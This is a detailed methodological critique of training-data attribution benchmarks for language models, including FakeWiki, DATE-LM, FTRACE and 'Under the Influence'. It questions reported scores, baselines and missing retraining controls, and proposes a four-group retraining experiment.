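SteerFuse is based on an intervention in the target model. Just before the model produces each token of its answer, one could mix a document's vector into its hidden state and see whether the answer becomes more probable. Let $h_i$ be the final-layer state from which the model predicts the answer's $i$-th token, $y_i$, and let $v_D$ be the average final-layer state over the tokens of document $D$. The mixed state is

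$$\tilde h_i=(1-\alpha)h_i+\alpha v_D$$

where $\alpha$ sets how much of the document goes in. The exact score of a document is the total rise in the log-probability of the answer. Computing it means running the model again for every document, so Li and colleagues approximate it.

For a small $\alpha$, the rise is roughly proportional to the slope:

$$\Delta(D)\approx\alpha\sum_i g_i\cdot(v_D-h_i)$$

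Here $g_i$ is the gradient of the log-probability of $y_i$ with respect to $h_i$. The part with $h_i$ is the same for every document, so the ranking depends only on $\sum_i g_i\cdot v_D$. The program can store the document vectors once and reuse them for every response.

At the final layer, the gradient has a simple form. To choose the next token, the model compares its hidden state with a table $W$ that has one row per token in its vocabulary. The gradient is the row of the token it produced, minus the average of all rows weighted by their probabilities:

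$$g_i=W_{y_i}-\sum_w p(w)\,W_w$$

SteerFuse drops the average and uses $W_{y_i}$ alone. Its activation score is the cosine between $\sum_i W_{y_i}$ and $v_D$. Li and colleagues warn that the missing average can matter when the model's probability was spread over several tokens. When the model was nearly certain, the exact gradient is close to zero, but without the average the row $W_{y_i}$ keeps its full weight. Yu and colleagues deliberately produce a similar effect to correct for saturation, by computing gradients from a token's log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, instead of its log-probability.

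The activation score is probably closer to word matching than you would expect from its derivation. The product $W_{y}\cdot v_D$ is the raw score that the model would give token $y$ if the document's average state were its current state. The model uses each final-layer state to predict the next token, so the average over an article about rapeseed oil should give high scores to "rapeseed" and related words. This is an inference from the formula, and Li and colleagues don't test it.

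SteerFuse cuts long documents into chunks, uses the best chunk's activation score, and combines it with a text search:

$$\text{score}(D)=\lambda\,z_{\text{text}}(D)+(1-\lambda)\,z_{\text{act}}(D)$$

Each $z$ is the number of standard deviations by which a document's score exceeds the average. The text score is the cosine similarity between the MiniLM embeddings of the document and the query, which consists of the question and response. Li and colleagues chose $\lambda$ on validation data for each target model and form of question. Most values lie between 0.75 and 1, where 1 means text search alone.

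### The reported scores

The table gives Recall@10 averaged over the nine target models. The last column compares ScoringModel with the best baseline for each model and form of question.

| Questions | SteerFuse | ScoringModel | ScoringModel's lead over the best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 69.2 | 77.2 | 21.5 |
| Word substitution | 30.5 | 44.4 | 5.3 |
| Role-play frame | 50.1 | 62.5 | 19.6 |
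| Unrelated filler | 47.0 | 59.2 | 22.5 |
| Indirect rewriting | 14.5 | 17.7 | 5.7 |
| Average | 42.3 | 52.2 | 14.9 |

ScoringModel beat the best baseline in 41 of the 45 combinations of target model and question form, and SteerFuse did so in 32. Three of ScoringModel's four losses were on questions with word substitution, and the other was on indirect questions with TinyLlama. Retraining ScoringModel from three random starting points changed its scores by about one point on average, so random variation in training doesn't explain leads of 20 points.

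Recall@1, which requires a correct source to be ranked first, is lower. On plain questions, ScoringModel reached 59.6 for Mistral 7B and 56.2 for Llama 3.1 8B. On indirect questions, it reached 8.4 and 9.2 for the same two models. For Llama 3.2 3B, it scored 40.5 on plain questions, below the 45.2 of an untrained MiniLM search.

Some of the figures are hard to reconcile. In most rankings, correct sources become rarer further down the list, so the score rises quickly at first and then levels off. In the table below, only Mistral's word-substitution scores follow this pattern.

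| ScoringModel's results | Recall@1 | Recall@5 | Recall@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, word substitution | 19.9 | 31.0 | 35.5 |
| TinyLlama, word substitution | 2.4 | 4.8 | 23.8 |
| Llama 2 7B, word substitution | 4.9 | 9.3 | 40.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, word substitution | 7.8 | 14.4 | 50.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, plain questions | 40.5 | 53.6 | 76.5 |

If the scores for Llama 2 7B all came from one ranking, the highest-ranked correct source would be in places six to ten for 31 percent of questions but in the top five for only 9 percent. This is possible but would be strange. More likely, the Recall@10 figures come from a different version of ScoringModel than the other figures.

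The comparison of features supports the same conclusion. Li and colleagues found that text embeddings did best on plain questions, averaging in the high 70s, so a version chosen on those questions should usually be the one that uses text embeddings. Under word substitution, hidden states scored more than three times as high as text embeddings and about twice as high as the joined features. If the reported 44.4 for word substitution came from text embeddings, hidden states would have scored above 133 percent, which is impossible. If it came from the joined features, they would have scored about 89 percent, far above anything in the results.

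So the average of 52.2 may combine scores from the best features for each form of question, although Li and colleagues describe one choice per target model. If it does, an auditor could match it only by knowing in advance how a question had been reworded. Publishing every version's score for every form of question would show whether this is the case.

### A plain-question score that hardly depends on the model

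ScoringModel's Recall@10 on plain questions is between 76.5 and 78.2 for every target model. With about 3,535 test questions, sampling error alone is about 0.7 points per score, so the nine results are practically the same.

That is odd for a method that traces what a particular model learned. The target models differ in size and developer, so they probably didn't all learn the same share of the invented facts. Their responses also differed a lot in how well they worked as search queries. When MiniLM searched with the response alone, it scored 57.5 for TinyLlama and 7.3 for Qwen2.5 7B. ScoringModel scored 78.2 and 77.2 for the same two models.

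The question is the only part of the input that stays the same across all nine, and it usually names the article's topic. Text embeddings of the question and response were also the best features here, and they depend on the target model only through the words of its response. On plain questions, ScoringModel has probably learned to find the article the question is about and to ignore unhelpful responses. An inspector who wants a supporting document could use such a tool, but it would presumably score about the same on the responses of a model that had learned none of the facts.

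The word substitution results are the strongest argument for using more than text search. Li and colleagues take the success of hidden states in this case as evidence that the states carry source information that depends less on word choice.

A simpler explanation is that the text embeddings include the question, which word substitution has filled with misleading words. Under word substitution, MiniLM's untrained search did about three times as well when it used only the response. If the hidden states cover only the response, their advantage over text embeddings may come from excluding the question. Training ScoringModel on text embeddings of the response alone would show how much of the advantage remains.

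Combining methods also gave mixed results. On average, SteerFuse scored only 2.0 points higher than the better of its two parts, and text search supplied about 96 percent of the gain from combining them. The exception was again word substitution, where the activation score contributed about 7.5 points.

Adding a text search to ScoringModel helped more, raising Recall@10 by 5.5 points over the better of the two alone. The gains were largest for role-play (9.5) and filler (8.6) and smallest for indirect questions (1.0). In this combination, hidden states became the best features for word substitution, role-play and filler. They seem to contain useful information that MiniLM's vectors lack, though not necessarily a trace of training.

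### No test on a model that never saw the articles

The program gets a document's hidden states by running the target model on the document. The resulting vectors reflect what the model computes from the text it is given, whether or not it was trained on that text. A chat model that was not trained on the lamp article will probably still represent the words "rapeseed oil" in it much as it represents the same words in a response.

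The obvious control is to repeat the test with the original chat model, before continued pretraining on FakeWiki. Let $R(\theta)$ be ScoringModel's Recall@10 when the hidden states come from a model with weights $\theta$. The responses and documents stay fixed, and a new ScoringModel learns from each set of hidden states. The contribution of having trained on the articles is then

$$E=R(\theta_{\text{trained}})-R(\theta_{\text{original}})$$

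If $E$ is close to zero, the method matches content and would do equally well for a model that had never seen the source. A clearly positive $E$ would mean that continued pretraining made the sources easier to find. Text embeddings don't use the model's weights, so their $E$ is exactly zero for fixed responses, and no experiment is needed to show this.

Even a positive $E$ could mean either that continued pretraining left traces of individual articles or that it made the model better at representing FakeWiki's style in general. To tell these apart, researchers could train a target model on a random half of the articles and compare scores for the two halves. They would have to use the reference answers as the responses, because the model couldn't answer questions about articles it hadn't seen.

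Li and colleagues report neither test. The simple version would take little compute, since the original models can be downloaded and no target model needs new training.

An established check uses similar logic. In *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations* (2020), Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues ranked training examples with a trained classifier and again with a copy whose weights were random. A method fails if the two rankings are nearly the same, because its results then hardly depend on what the classifier learned. All five gradient measures passed, as did the cosine between last-layer hidden states. The cosine between the hidden states of all layers together failed, as did the dot product of last-layer hidden states.

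Passing that test would mean less for FakeWiki, because a language model with random weights can't process text usefully. Its hidden states will differ from a trained model's for reasons unrelated to the invented articles. The original chat model is a stricter comparison because it can already process text.

A useful attribution score doesn't prove that the model had seen the documents. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints*, computed attribution scores with models that had not trained on the data in question, and the scores remained informative across a range of tasks. They present this as a way to save computation.

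Research on membership inference, which tries to tell whether a given text was in a model's training data, ran into the same problem. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024) found that simple methods with no access to the model could separate training texts from other texts in the usual test sets, because the two groups differed in ways unrelated to training. The paper's remedy is to split the texts at random, as the half-and-half version of the FakeWiki control would do.

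*The Attribution Blind Spot* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tested whether one hidden-state signal differed between texts a model had trained on and texts it had not, and found no detectable difference. The researchers ran models on the same prompt with and without a context passage and measured how the hidden states shifted along their main direction of variation. For five Pythia models, they knew which texts came before a certain training step and which came after. They measured success as the chance that a text the model had trained on would score above one it had not, where 0.5 is guessing. The Pythia results were between 0.505 and 0.510, and every confidence interval included 0.5. The result for OLMo 2, with 7 billion weights, was 0.508. On the same texts, a similar signal did help predict whether the model would follow a passage or its own memory.

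The OLMo test could reliably detect only scores of about 0.57 or higher, so it may have missed a weak trace. The signal also differs from the averaged states that ScoringModel uses. Still, hidden states can help predict a model's behavior without revealing what it trained on.

Hidden states are also a poor substitute for gradients. Schoenegger and Roth found that averaged final-layer states, one of their twelve methods and the same kind of feature as in FakeWiki, agreed little with gradient-based scores. In tests with made-up functions and rules, Yu and colleagues found that raw similarity between final-layer states was weak at finding the supporting documents in every setting. They used the last token's state and no trained network, so a network like ScoringModel might extract more information from the states. But training the network to recognize supporting documents does not optimize it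 to rank influential ones higher.

### Missing and weak competitors

The lead over eleven baselines is less impressive than it sounds because none of them is a good word matcher. They don't include BM25. They include MinHash twice, once with the response as its query and once with the question added, but it could hardly have worked in either form. A question and its reference answer together have at most 25 words. An article with 500 different words that included all of them would have an overlap of only 25/500, or 0.05. The limit is higher for shorter articles, but MinHash compares runs of words, which match far less often than single words do.

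MinHash commonly uses 128 scrambling functions. With that many, an overlap of 0.01 produces about one match, so most of the ranking is noise. MinHash's Recall@10 is between 0.0 and 0.5 percent for the nine models, while picking ten documents at random would succeed for roughly 0.2 percent of questions. These scores don't show how well word matching works in general.

BM25 would be harder to beat because the invented names are so rare. *Salient Phrase Aware Dense Retrieval* (2021) compares BM25 with dense retrievers on simple questions about named people and things. BM25 had a useful passage in its top 20 for 70.8 percent of questions, compared with 56.6 percent for DPR, an early dense retriever. Training a dense retriever to imitate BM25 raised the figure to 68.4 or 69.4 percent, depending on the training data. ScoringModel's training may similarly teach it to give more weight to the names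 that MiniLM's vectors contain.

The dense retrievers tested on FakeWiki are newer than DPR, so the gap may be smaller. But most of them had no training on FakeWiki, and dense retrievers are known to be weak on collections they were not trained on. *Simple Entity-Centric Questions Challenge Dense Retrievers* cites a comparison in which they did worse than BM25 on most such collections. ScoringModel was trained on up to about 14,000 questions about articles from the same three generators, so part of its lead comes from that training. A fairer comparison would be with one of the same encoders, fine-tuned on the same questions and wrong documents.

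The choice of baselines has already changed ScoringModel's lead once. In an earlier abstract of the paper, which mentions seven baselines, the strongest averages 35.0, while the best of the later eleven averages 37.3. ScoringModel averages 52.2 in both versions. BM25 might narrow the lead further, particularly for plain questions, role-play and filler, where the question still contains the name.

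### Do larger models gain more?

Li and colleagues report that ScoringModel's lead over the baselines is largest for the larger target models. They suggest that "larger LLM hidden states encode more recoverable provenance information." The table gives the average Recall@10 over the four reworded question forms.

| Target model | ScoringModel | Best baseline | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 49.2 | 44.4 | 4.8 |
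| TinyLlama 1.1B | 40.3 | 37.9 | 2.4 |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 43.0 | 32.1 | 10.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 49.4 | 39.9 | 9.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 46.6 | 37.9 | 8.8 |
| Llama 2 7B | 42.0 | 23.0 | 19.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 41.5 | 24.6 | 17.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.1 | 24.2 | 26.9 |
| Qwen3 8B | 50.4 | 30.3 | 20.0 |

ScoringModel's average score barely changes with model size, from 45.5 for the four models with up to 3 billion weights to 46.3 for the five larger ones. If larger models made sources easier to recover, its score should rise. Its lead over the baseline grows because the baseline's average falls from 38.6 to 28.0. The baseline score is not lower for every large model. Qwen2.5 7B has the same baseline score as TinyLlama, and ScoringModel's lead is smaller for Qwen2.5 7B than for Qwen2 1.5B.

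The same four models, Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, stand out in SteerFuse's results. SteerFuse includes a MiniLM search that uses the question and response as its query. That search is also one of the baselines, and the next table compares it with SteerFuse on plain questions.

| Target model | Recall@10, SteerFuse | Recall@10, MiniLM | Recall@1, SteerFuse | Recall@1, MiniLM |
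|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 69.5 | 69.2 | 48.7 | 48.8 |
| TinyLlama 1.1B | 78.3 | 77.1 | 58.3 | 57.0 |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 61.3 | 61.3 | 41.0 | 41.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 64.9 | 64.9 | 45.2 | 45.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 70.9 | 70.9 | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Llama 2 7B | 66.3 | 33.7 | 45.2 | 9.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 77.4 | 40.6 | 57.7 | 11.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.8 | 28.9 | 37.6 | 7.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 76.4 | 39.7 | 56.2 | 11.2 |

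For the first five models, SteerFuse and its text-search part score almost the same. For the other four, SteerFuse scores about twice as high at Recall@10 and five times as high at Recall@1. Li and colleagues don't explain the difference.

The activation signal seems unlikely to be much stronger in those four models. It would have to produce nearly all of the results there by itself, yet it received small weights, and text search supplied 96 percent of the gain from fusion.

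The factor of five may instead come from a difference in how recall was calculated, though this is only an inference from the scores. SteerFuse's Recall@1 is between 4.97 and 5.02 times MiniLM's for all four models. Suppose that each article has five correct versions and that MiniLM's scores for these models use the other definition of recall, the share of all correct sources found. A method that ranks a correct source first would then score 20 percent instead of 100, because it has found one of five. A MiniLM search exactly as good as SteerFuse would therefore have one fifth of its Recall@1, as in the table. At Recall@10 the ratio would be smaller, because the top ten can contain several correct versions.

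The BGE and Contriever scores seem to have the same problem for all nine models. When the query is TinyLlama's response to a plain question, Recall@1 is 42.5 with MiniLM, 8.8 with BGE and 9.0 with Contriever. Multiplying the last two by five gives 44.0 and 45.0, which are much more plausible for encoders of this kind. No BGE or Contriever score at Recall@1 exceeds 20, the maximum under the stricter definition.

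If this explanation is right, the comparison for those four models used ScoringModel's score under the lenient definition and baseline scores under the strict one, and larger models didn't make text search worse. The best baseline's average of 37.3 would then be too low, though the published figures don't allow an exact correction at Recall@10. Nineteen of SteerFuse's 32 wins over the best baseline come from these four models.

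With the Recall@1 scores corrected, BGE with the question and response as its query would rank a correct source first for 64.0 percent of Mistral's plain questions, compared with 59.6 percent for ScoringModel. It would beat ScoringModel for six of the nine target models. For three of those six, ScoringModel's Recall@1 may come from a different version than its Recall@10, but the plain-question scores for Mistral, Qwen3 8B and TinyLlama show no such problem. Under word substitution, BGE with only the response as its query would score 63.5 percent for Qwen3 8B, compared with 35.1 percent for ScoringModel.

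With the correction, the target models' responses would also seem to matter less for text search. MiniLM's Recall@1 on plain questions falls from 57.0 for TinyLlama to 7.5 for Llama 3.1 8B. If both scores used the lenient definition, it would fall only to about 37.5. Llama 3.1 8B's responses would still make worse queries than TinyLlama's, but by far less than the published scores suggest. Li and colleagues could check this by recomputing the baselines' recall from the rankings they already have.

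## Altering or removing facts and retraining the model

Li and colleagues know which FakeWiki articles state a fact because they invented the fact. Other researchers plant a false fact in a model's training data and see whether the model repeats it, or they remove documents and retrain the model to see whether its answers change. Both kinds of experiment test the training data's influence on the answers, which FakeWiki does not score.

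### Planted errors in DATE-LM

For the factual part of DATE-LM, Jiao and colleagues used short statements about real people, places and things, each ending in a brief answer. They built the test in this order:

1. They picked 20 answers at random, such as countries, companies and sports positions, and collected all the statements with those answers.
2. They set aside a tenth of the statements as test questions and kept the rest for training.
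3. In half of the training statements for each answer, they replaced the answer with one fixed wrong answer. Italy, for example, became Canada.
4. They added 3,000 unrelated facts, for a training set of 5,473 items.
5. They fine-tuned a model on this set and put the test questions to it five times.
6. They kept only the questions to which the model gave the planted wrong answer all five times.

Llama 3.1 8B gave the planted wrong answer to 43.6 percent of the test questions when its training included the altered statements, and to 1.9 percent when it did not. The effect was weaker in two models with 1 billion weights. With the altered statements, the rate rose from 0.8 to 13.6 percent for Llama 3.2 and from 2.3 to 9.1 percent for Pythia. The altered statements, as a group, therefore caused most of these wrong answers.

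An attribution method then has to find the altered statements behind each wrong answer. Across the three models, recall@50, the share of these statements ranked in the top 50, was 0.236 to 0.313 for BM25 and 0.493 to 0.626 for gradient similarity, the cosine between two gradients. Each answer has about 62 altered statements on average, so even a perfect ranking could reach only about 0.8 for a typical answer. The same researchers had found BM25 far ahead on FTRACE.

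### Sources that do not state the fact

In DATE-LM, one altered training statement places the creation of caciocavallo, an Italian cheese, in Canada. One test question asks where Pietro Ferrero died. The true answer is Italy, but the fine-tuned model outputs Canada. DATE-LM counts the cheese statement as a correct source for this answer.

No reader could learn where Ferrero died by reading the statement about the cheese, so it doesn't support the answer under any of the definitions Worledge and colleagues proposed. But the statement may still have influenced the answer. The model probably already associated both the cheese and the man with Italy, and the altered statements taught it to say "Canada" in some places where it would have said "Italy." A developer trying to remove the error would want to find the statement about the cheese, but a fact-checker would have no use for it.

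Jiao and colleagues write that altering the answers breaks the word overlap between questions and sources, but the overlap is low mainly because question and source are about different subjects. They still share the planted word, which probably explains why BM25 did fairly well at ranking one correct source near the top, with a mean reciprocal rank of 0.683 to 0.826.

The labels also have a weakness, because they count every altered statement with the same swap equally. Nobody checked whether the statement about the cheese affected the answer about Ferrero. Removing statements and retraining the model is one way to check.

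### Removing the top-ranked statements

For each method, Jiao and colleagues removed the ten highest-ranked statements per answer, at most 200 in all, and retrained the model. They then asked the retrained model the questions that the first model had always answered wrongly. The table shows how often the retrained models still gave the planted answer, so lower is better. "Gradient product" is gradient similarity without scaling the gradients to equal length.

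| Method | Recall@50, Llama 3.1 8B | Wrong answers left, Llama 3.1 8B | Wrong answers left, Llama 3.2 1B | Wrong answers left, Pythia 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.313 | 0.273 | 0.222 | 0.179 |
| Hidden states | 0.625 | 0.202 | 0.283 | 0.133 |
| Gradient product | 0.226 | 0.325 | 0.241 | 0.170 |
| Gradient similarity | 0.626 | 0.010 | 0.102 | 0.127 |
| LESS (gradients) | 0.491 | 0.230 | 0.148 | 0.124 |

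On the 8B model, hidden states and gradient similarity found the same share of the altered statements. But removing the examples picked by hidden states left a fifth of the wrong answers in place, while removing those picked by gradient similarity left only 1 percent. If this difference is real, two methods can find labeled sources equally well but differ greatly in how well they find the sources that cause the model's answers.

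Jiao and colleagues chose only questions to which the first model gave the planted answer, so even the worst method seems to have eliminated two thirds of the errors by removing ten of about 62 altered statements per answer. Some of that drop would probably have happened anyway, since a model retrained on the same data doesn't repeat exactly the same mistakes. We can't tell how much, because Jiao and colleagues don't report results for retraining with nothing removed or with random statements removed.

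The design also makes a model's answers easy to change. For each answer, the training data starts with as many true statements as altered ones, so removing ten altered ones gives the true answer a majority. The test is therefore sensitive to good attribution, but also to chance. The five runs behind each figure are five rounds of questions, apparently to a single retrained model.

The results for the smaller models add little evidence. The test set has only about 275 questions, so at most about 25 could have qualified for Pythia, 37 for Llama 3.2 and 120 for Llama 3.1 8B. The gap between BM25 and LESS on Pythia is only one or two questions.

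DATE-LM's safety test suggests how much results can vary when a model is retrained. Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful responses to 60.0 percent of one set of prompts after training on a mixture with 70 unsafe examples, and to 56.0 percent after training without them. The hidden-state method had ranked the unsafe examples almost perfectly, so removing its 30 highest-ranked examples should have brought the rate closer to 56 percent. Instead, the rate rose to 74.0 percent. A difference of 19 points between two methods on the altered facts is larger than this rise, but not by enough to show which method is better with only one retraining per method.

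### Removing sources on FTRACE

The best-known removal experiment used real facts. *TRAK* (2023) introduced a method of the same name that compresses gradients with random projections, corrects for curvature, and combines scores from separately trained models. On FTRACE-TREx, the method had a mean reciprocal rank of 0.42, well below BM25's 0.77.

The researchers then picked 50 questions that a small version of mT5 answered correctly after fine-tuning. They made three reduced training sets: one without the sentences that TRAK ranked as most important for these questions, one without BM25's top results, and one without the sentences that Akyürek and colleagues had labeled as stating the facts. Removing TRAK's sentences lowered accuracy by 34 percent, removing BM25's lowered it by 10 percent, and removing the labeled sentences lowered it by 12 percent. These figures are averages over eight models,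 which makes them more reliable than the DATE-LM figures.

The 12 percent is perhaps the most surprising result, because the third training set should have contained no sentence that states any of the facts, yet the model still got most of the answers right. mT5's pretraining had included Wikipedia, so the model may have already learned many of the facts, with fine-tuning only making them easier to retrieve. The labels may also have missed some sentences that state the facts. Either way, the labeled sentences were not necessary for most of the answers that FTRACE-TREx traces to them.

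*TRAK* concludes that its low retrieval score is "an artifact of the FTRACE-TREX benchmark." I think this is well supported if the goal is to find influential text. But a sentence can affect many answers at once, for example by teaching the model how to fill in blanks. Removing it would lower accuracy without identifying where any one fact came from. The reported drop in accuracy covers only the 50 chosen questions. Testing the same retrained models on other facts would show how much of the drop was general.

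Jiao and colleagues found a similar pattern with newer models. On their version of FTRACE with Llama 3.1 8B, where BM25 had done well, LESS found only 3.6 percent of the labeled sources in its top 50. Yet the model answered 29.3 percent of the questions correctly when retrained without LESS's top ten results, compared with 39.3 percent when retrained without BM25's. Removing LESS's results also caused the larger drop on both smaller models. These comparisons again do not include a model retrained with nothing removed.

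Removal tests can also show improvements that might not appear in retrieval scores. Yu and colleagues applied their correction for saturation to three gradient methods on FTRACE-TREx. The correction improved removal-and-retraining results for all three, by a factor of up to 4.9.

### Subtracting the influence on a near miss

An influence score for a whole response mixes several effects. A training document may have made the stated fact more probable, or only the topic, the sentence form or the length. Ladhak, Durmus and Hashimoto (2022), in *Contrastive Error Attribution for Finetuned Language Models*, proposed subtracting the effects that have nothing to do with the fact. Let $S(d,r)$ be any score for how much document $d$ promoted response $r$, and let $r'$ be a response that differs from $r$ only in the point of interest. The influence contrast is

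$$C(d)=S(d,r)-S(d,r')$$

Suppose a model summarizes a football report about England with "China have reached the quarter-finals." Thousands of football summaries in the training data promote this sentence, but they promote the same sentence with "England" about equally, so their contrast is close to zero. A training summary that wrongly replaced England with China promotes only the China version, so it keeps a high score.

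Ladhak and colleagues tested this with planted errors much like DATE-LM's. They took news articles with short summaries and chose four pairs of places, such as England and China. Where an article and its summary both mentioned England, they changed England to China in the summary half the time. This altered 2,383 summaries, or 1.2 percent of the training data. They gave each tracing method five of the resulting errors per pair.

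The paper's own method makes two copies of the model, trains one for a few steps on the wrong summaries and the other on the corrected ones, and scores every training example by the difference between the two copies' losses. It then trains a classifier on the 500 highest-scoring and 500 lowest-scoring examples to find more examples like the highest-scoring ones. On a scale where 100 means that every altered summary ranks above everything else, the method averaged 93.2 over the four pairs, compared with 12.9 for BM25 and 3.2 for TracIn.

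The contrast accounts for most of this. For the pair London and Belfast, the full method scored 96.4, compared with 86.5 without the classifier and 17.7 without the contrast. Adding a contrast and a classifier to TracIn raised its score on the same pair from 2.1 to 86.8, so TracIn scored poorly here largely because of what it was used to explain.

They also ran a removal test on errors that nobody had planted. A model trained on *New York Times* summaries named people who were not in the article at a rate of 18.1 percent. Removing 20,000 training examples and retraining lowered the rate to 17.2 percent when the examples were chosen with TracIn, 16.0 percent with BM25 and 11.9 percent with the contrast method. Removing about 23,000 examples that an automatic check had flagged for the same error lowered it to 7.1 percent. DATE-LM's removal results would be much easier to interpret with similar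 figures for the model before removal and for removing examples flagged by a direct check.

The contrast requires someone to supply $r'$, which for a false claim means knowing the correct answer or at least a plausible alternative. This isn't much work when the goal is to clean a dataset, since Ladhak and colleagues needed only 20 corrected summaries for the *New York Times* experiment. An auditor with a single unfamiliar claim may find it harder.

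### Training with and without a property

The most careful recent test combines retraining with the influence contrast. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, wanted to know whether influence scores find the training text that a model needed for a particular ability. Their procedure has three steps:

1. **Isolate.** They split the training text into sentences that have a certain property and sentences that don't.
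2. **Verify.** They train one model on everything and another only on the sentences without the property. They keep the test items that the first model gets right and the second gets wrong.
3. **Recover.** They rank training sentences by their influence on those items and check whether the sentences with the property come out on top.

Most attribution benchmarks lack the second step, which tests whether the model needed the supposed source to produce its answer. A method gets credit for finding the source only after this test.

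Sindlinger and colleagues trained models with the GPT-2 architecture from scratch on up to 5.6 billion tokens. Four of the properties they studied are points of grammar, tested with pairs such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself." The others are facts, such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland. For each fact that the full model got right, they removed every training sentence that mentioned both names, such as Warsaw and Poland. They also removed sentences that mentioned only one of the names, unless that name occurred in 30,000 or more sentences.

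The table gives results for the largest models. Precision@10 is the share of the ten highest-ranked sentences that had the property, using the best of three influence methods. For grammar, the models chose between two sentences, so guessing gives 50 percent. For facts, they had to rank the right answer first in three different wordings, and guessing almost never succeeds.

| Property | Accuracy, full training | Accuracy, property removed | Best Precision@10 |
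|---|---|---|---|
| "There are few cars" (not "all cars") | 98.1% | 91.3% | 86% |
| Words like "anymore" that need a negation | 86.0% | 54.0% | 51% |
| "Which girls ran?" (not "Which ran girls?") | 58.7% | 44.5% | 50% |
| "The boy hurt himself" (not "herself") | 75.0% | 49.9% | 30% |
| Facts, public-domain and openly licensed text | 18.8% | 15.1% | 35% |
| Facts, Wikipedia | 20.5% | 17.3% | 26% |

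Influence scores did much better than chance, since the relevant sentences are a tiny part of the millions ranked. But for facts, most of the top ten sentences did not mention both of the things that the fact connects. With one influence method on Wikipedia, 66 percent of the top ten mentioned only one, such as Paris without France. Some were fragments like "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues attribute these fragments to scaling gradients to equal length, which gives a single name more weight in a very short text.

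A sentence about Paris alone could still have helped the model learn the fact. The second model was also trained without many such sentences, so some of the sentences scored as misses may be among those whose removal erased the fact. The measured precision for facts is therefore probably somewhat too low.

BM25 found the relevant sentences for "himself" with 100 percent precision, but its other results were at best about as good as those of the influence methods. Both outcomes are largely due to scoring sentences by the contrast between the two versions of a test item. Words that occur in both versions add equally to BM25's two scores and cancel out. For "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Germany," this leaves the weight of "France" minus the weight of "Germany," so any sentence about France scores well, even if it doesn't mention Paris. For "himself" and "herself," only the reflexive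 pronoun remains. Sindlinger and colleagues had split the training text by searching for those same pronouns, so BM25 could hardly fail. When they ranked sentences for the correct statement alone, BM25 improved substantially on facts.

In the verification step, the full Wikipedia model got 659 of the 3,221 facts that occurred often enough to be learnable right. The second model, trained without 2.3 million of the sentences, still got 398 of those facts right. It may have inferred some from related facts or from how common an answer is. It also got 158 facts right that the full model had got wrong.

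Some of these gains have a systematic cause. With Warsaw mostly gone from the training text, for example, it no longer competes with Prague as the capital of the Czech Republic. Other gains are probably random, because each model saw its sentences in a different order. Retraining alone could also make a model lose facts, so an unknown share of the 261 lost facts may be unrelated to the removed text. On the "himself" and "herself" items, the smallest model lost 276 after removal and gained 312. Training a second full model in another order would have measured this variation, but Sindlinger and colleagues had the resources for only one run of each.

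### Limits of retraining as ground truth

Retraining usually takes too much computation to serve as the definitive test of influence, though it is often treated as one. Jiao and colleagues note that even approximate versions of leave-one-out testing need hundreds of retrained models. In their safety experiments, fine-tuning one 8-billion-weight model took about 24 hours on one graphics processor. At that rate, retraining without each of FakeWiki's 3,537 articles in turn would take almost ten years, even without repeating runs to average out chance.

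Removing one document at a time also fails to identify the source of a fact that several documents state, such as the Quennard Lamp's fuel, which appears in two articles. Removing those documents together tests only their combined effect. Sindlinger and colleagues can show that a fact depended on something in the removed sentences, but not which sentence the model learned it from.

It is also unclear how far results from small models apply to larger ones. The largest model in *Under the Influence* has 356 million weights and learned about a fifth of the facts available to it. A larger model might learn a fact from fewer mentions and infer more from related text, which would make any single source less necessary. Within DATE-LM, the ranking of methods also changes between models. The gradient product had a Recall@50 of 0.466 on Pythia, ahead of hidden states at 0.376, but on Llama 3.1 8B it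 fell to 0.226 while hidden states rose to 0.625. Two methods that correct for curvature were too computationally demanding to run on the 8B model.

### One retraining run for FakeWiki

FakeWiki is unusually well suited to this kind of check because no outside text should state its facts. Li and colleagues would need only one more training run if they randomly assigned each article to one of four groups and left all anti-documents out of the training text.

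| Group | Versions in the training text | What accuracy on its questions would measure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original, paraphrase and retro-generated document | How much the model learns from all sources together |
| 2 | Original only | How much it learns without the rewritten versions |
| 3 | Retro-generated document only | Whether these documents teach the answers at all |
| 4 | None | How often the model answers correctly without any source |

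Each group would have about 884 articles and 4,420 questions, enough to detect differences of a few percentage points. Random variation in training would matter less than in the experiments above, because all four groups share one model. With one paraphrase and one retro-generated document per article, three passes over the text would total at most 7 million words, far less text than the billions of tokens in *Under the Influence*.

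If the model answered 50 percent of the questions correctly in the first group and 10 percent in the fourth, about four fifths of its correct answers in the first group would depend on the articles. The rest would be guesses or facts it already knew. The fourth group would also reveal the effect that Kirchenbauer and colleagues found, where a model improved on questions about invented events it had never read about.

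The third group would show whether documents like the article on bookbinding should count as sources. If accuracy in that group were no higher than in the fourth, the model would have learned nothing usable from those documents, and a method that ranks them first should get no credit for it.
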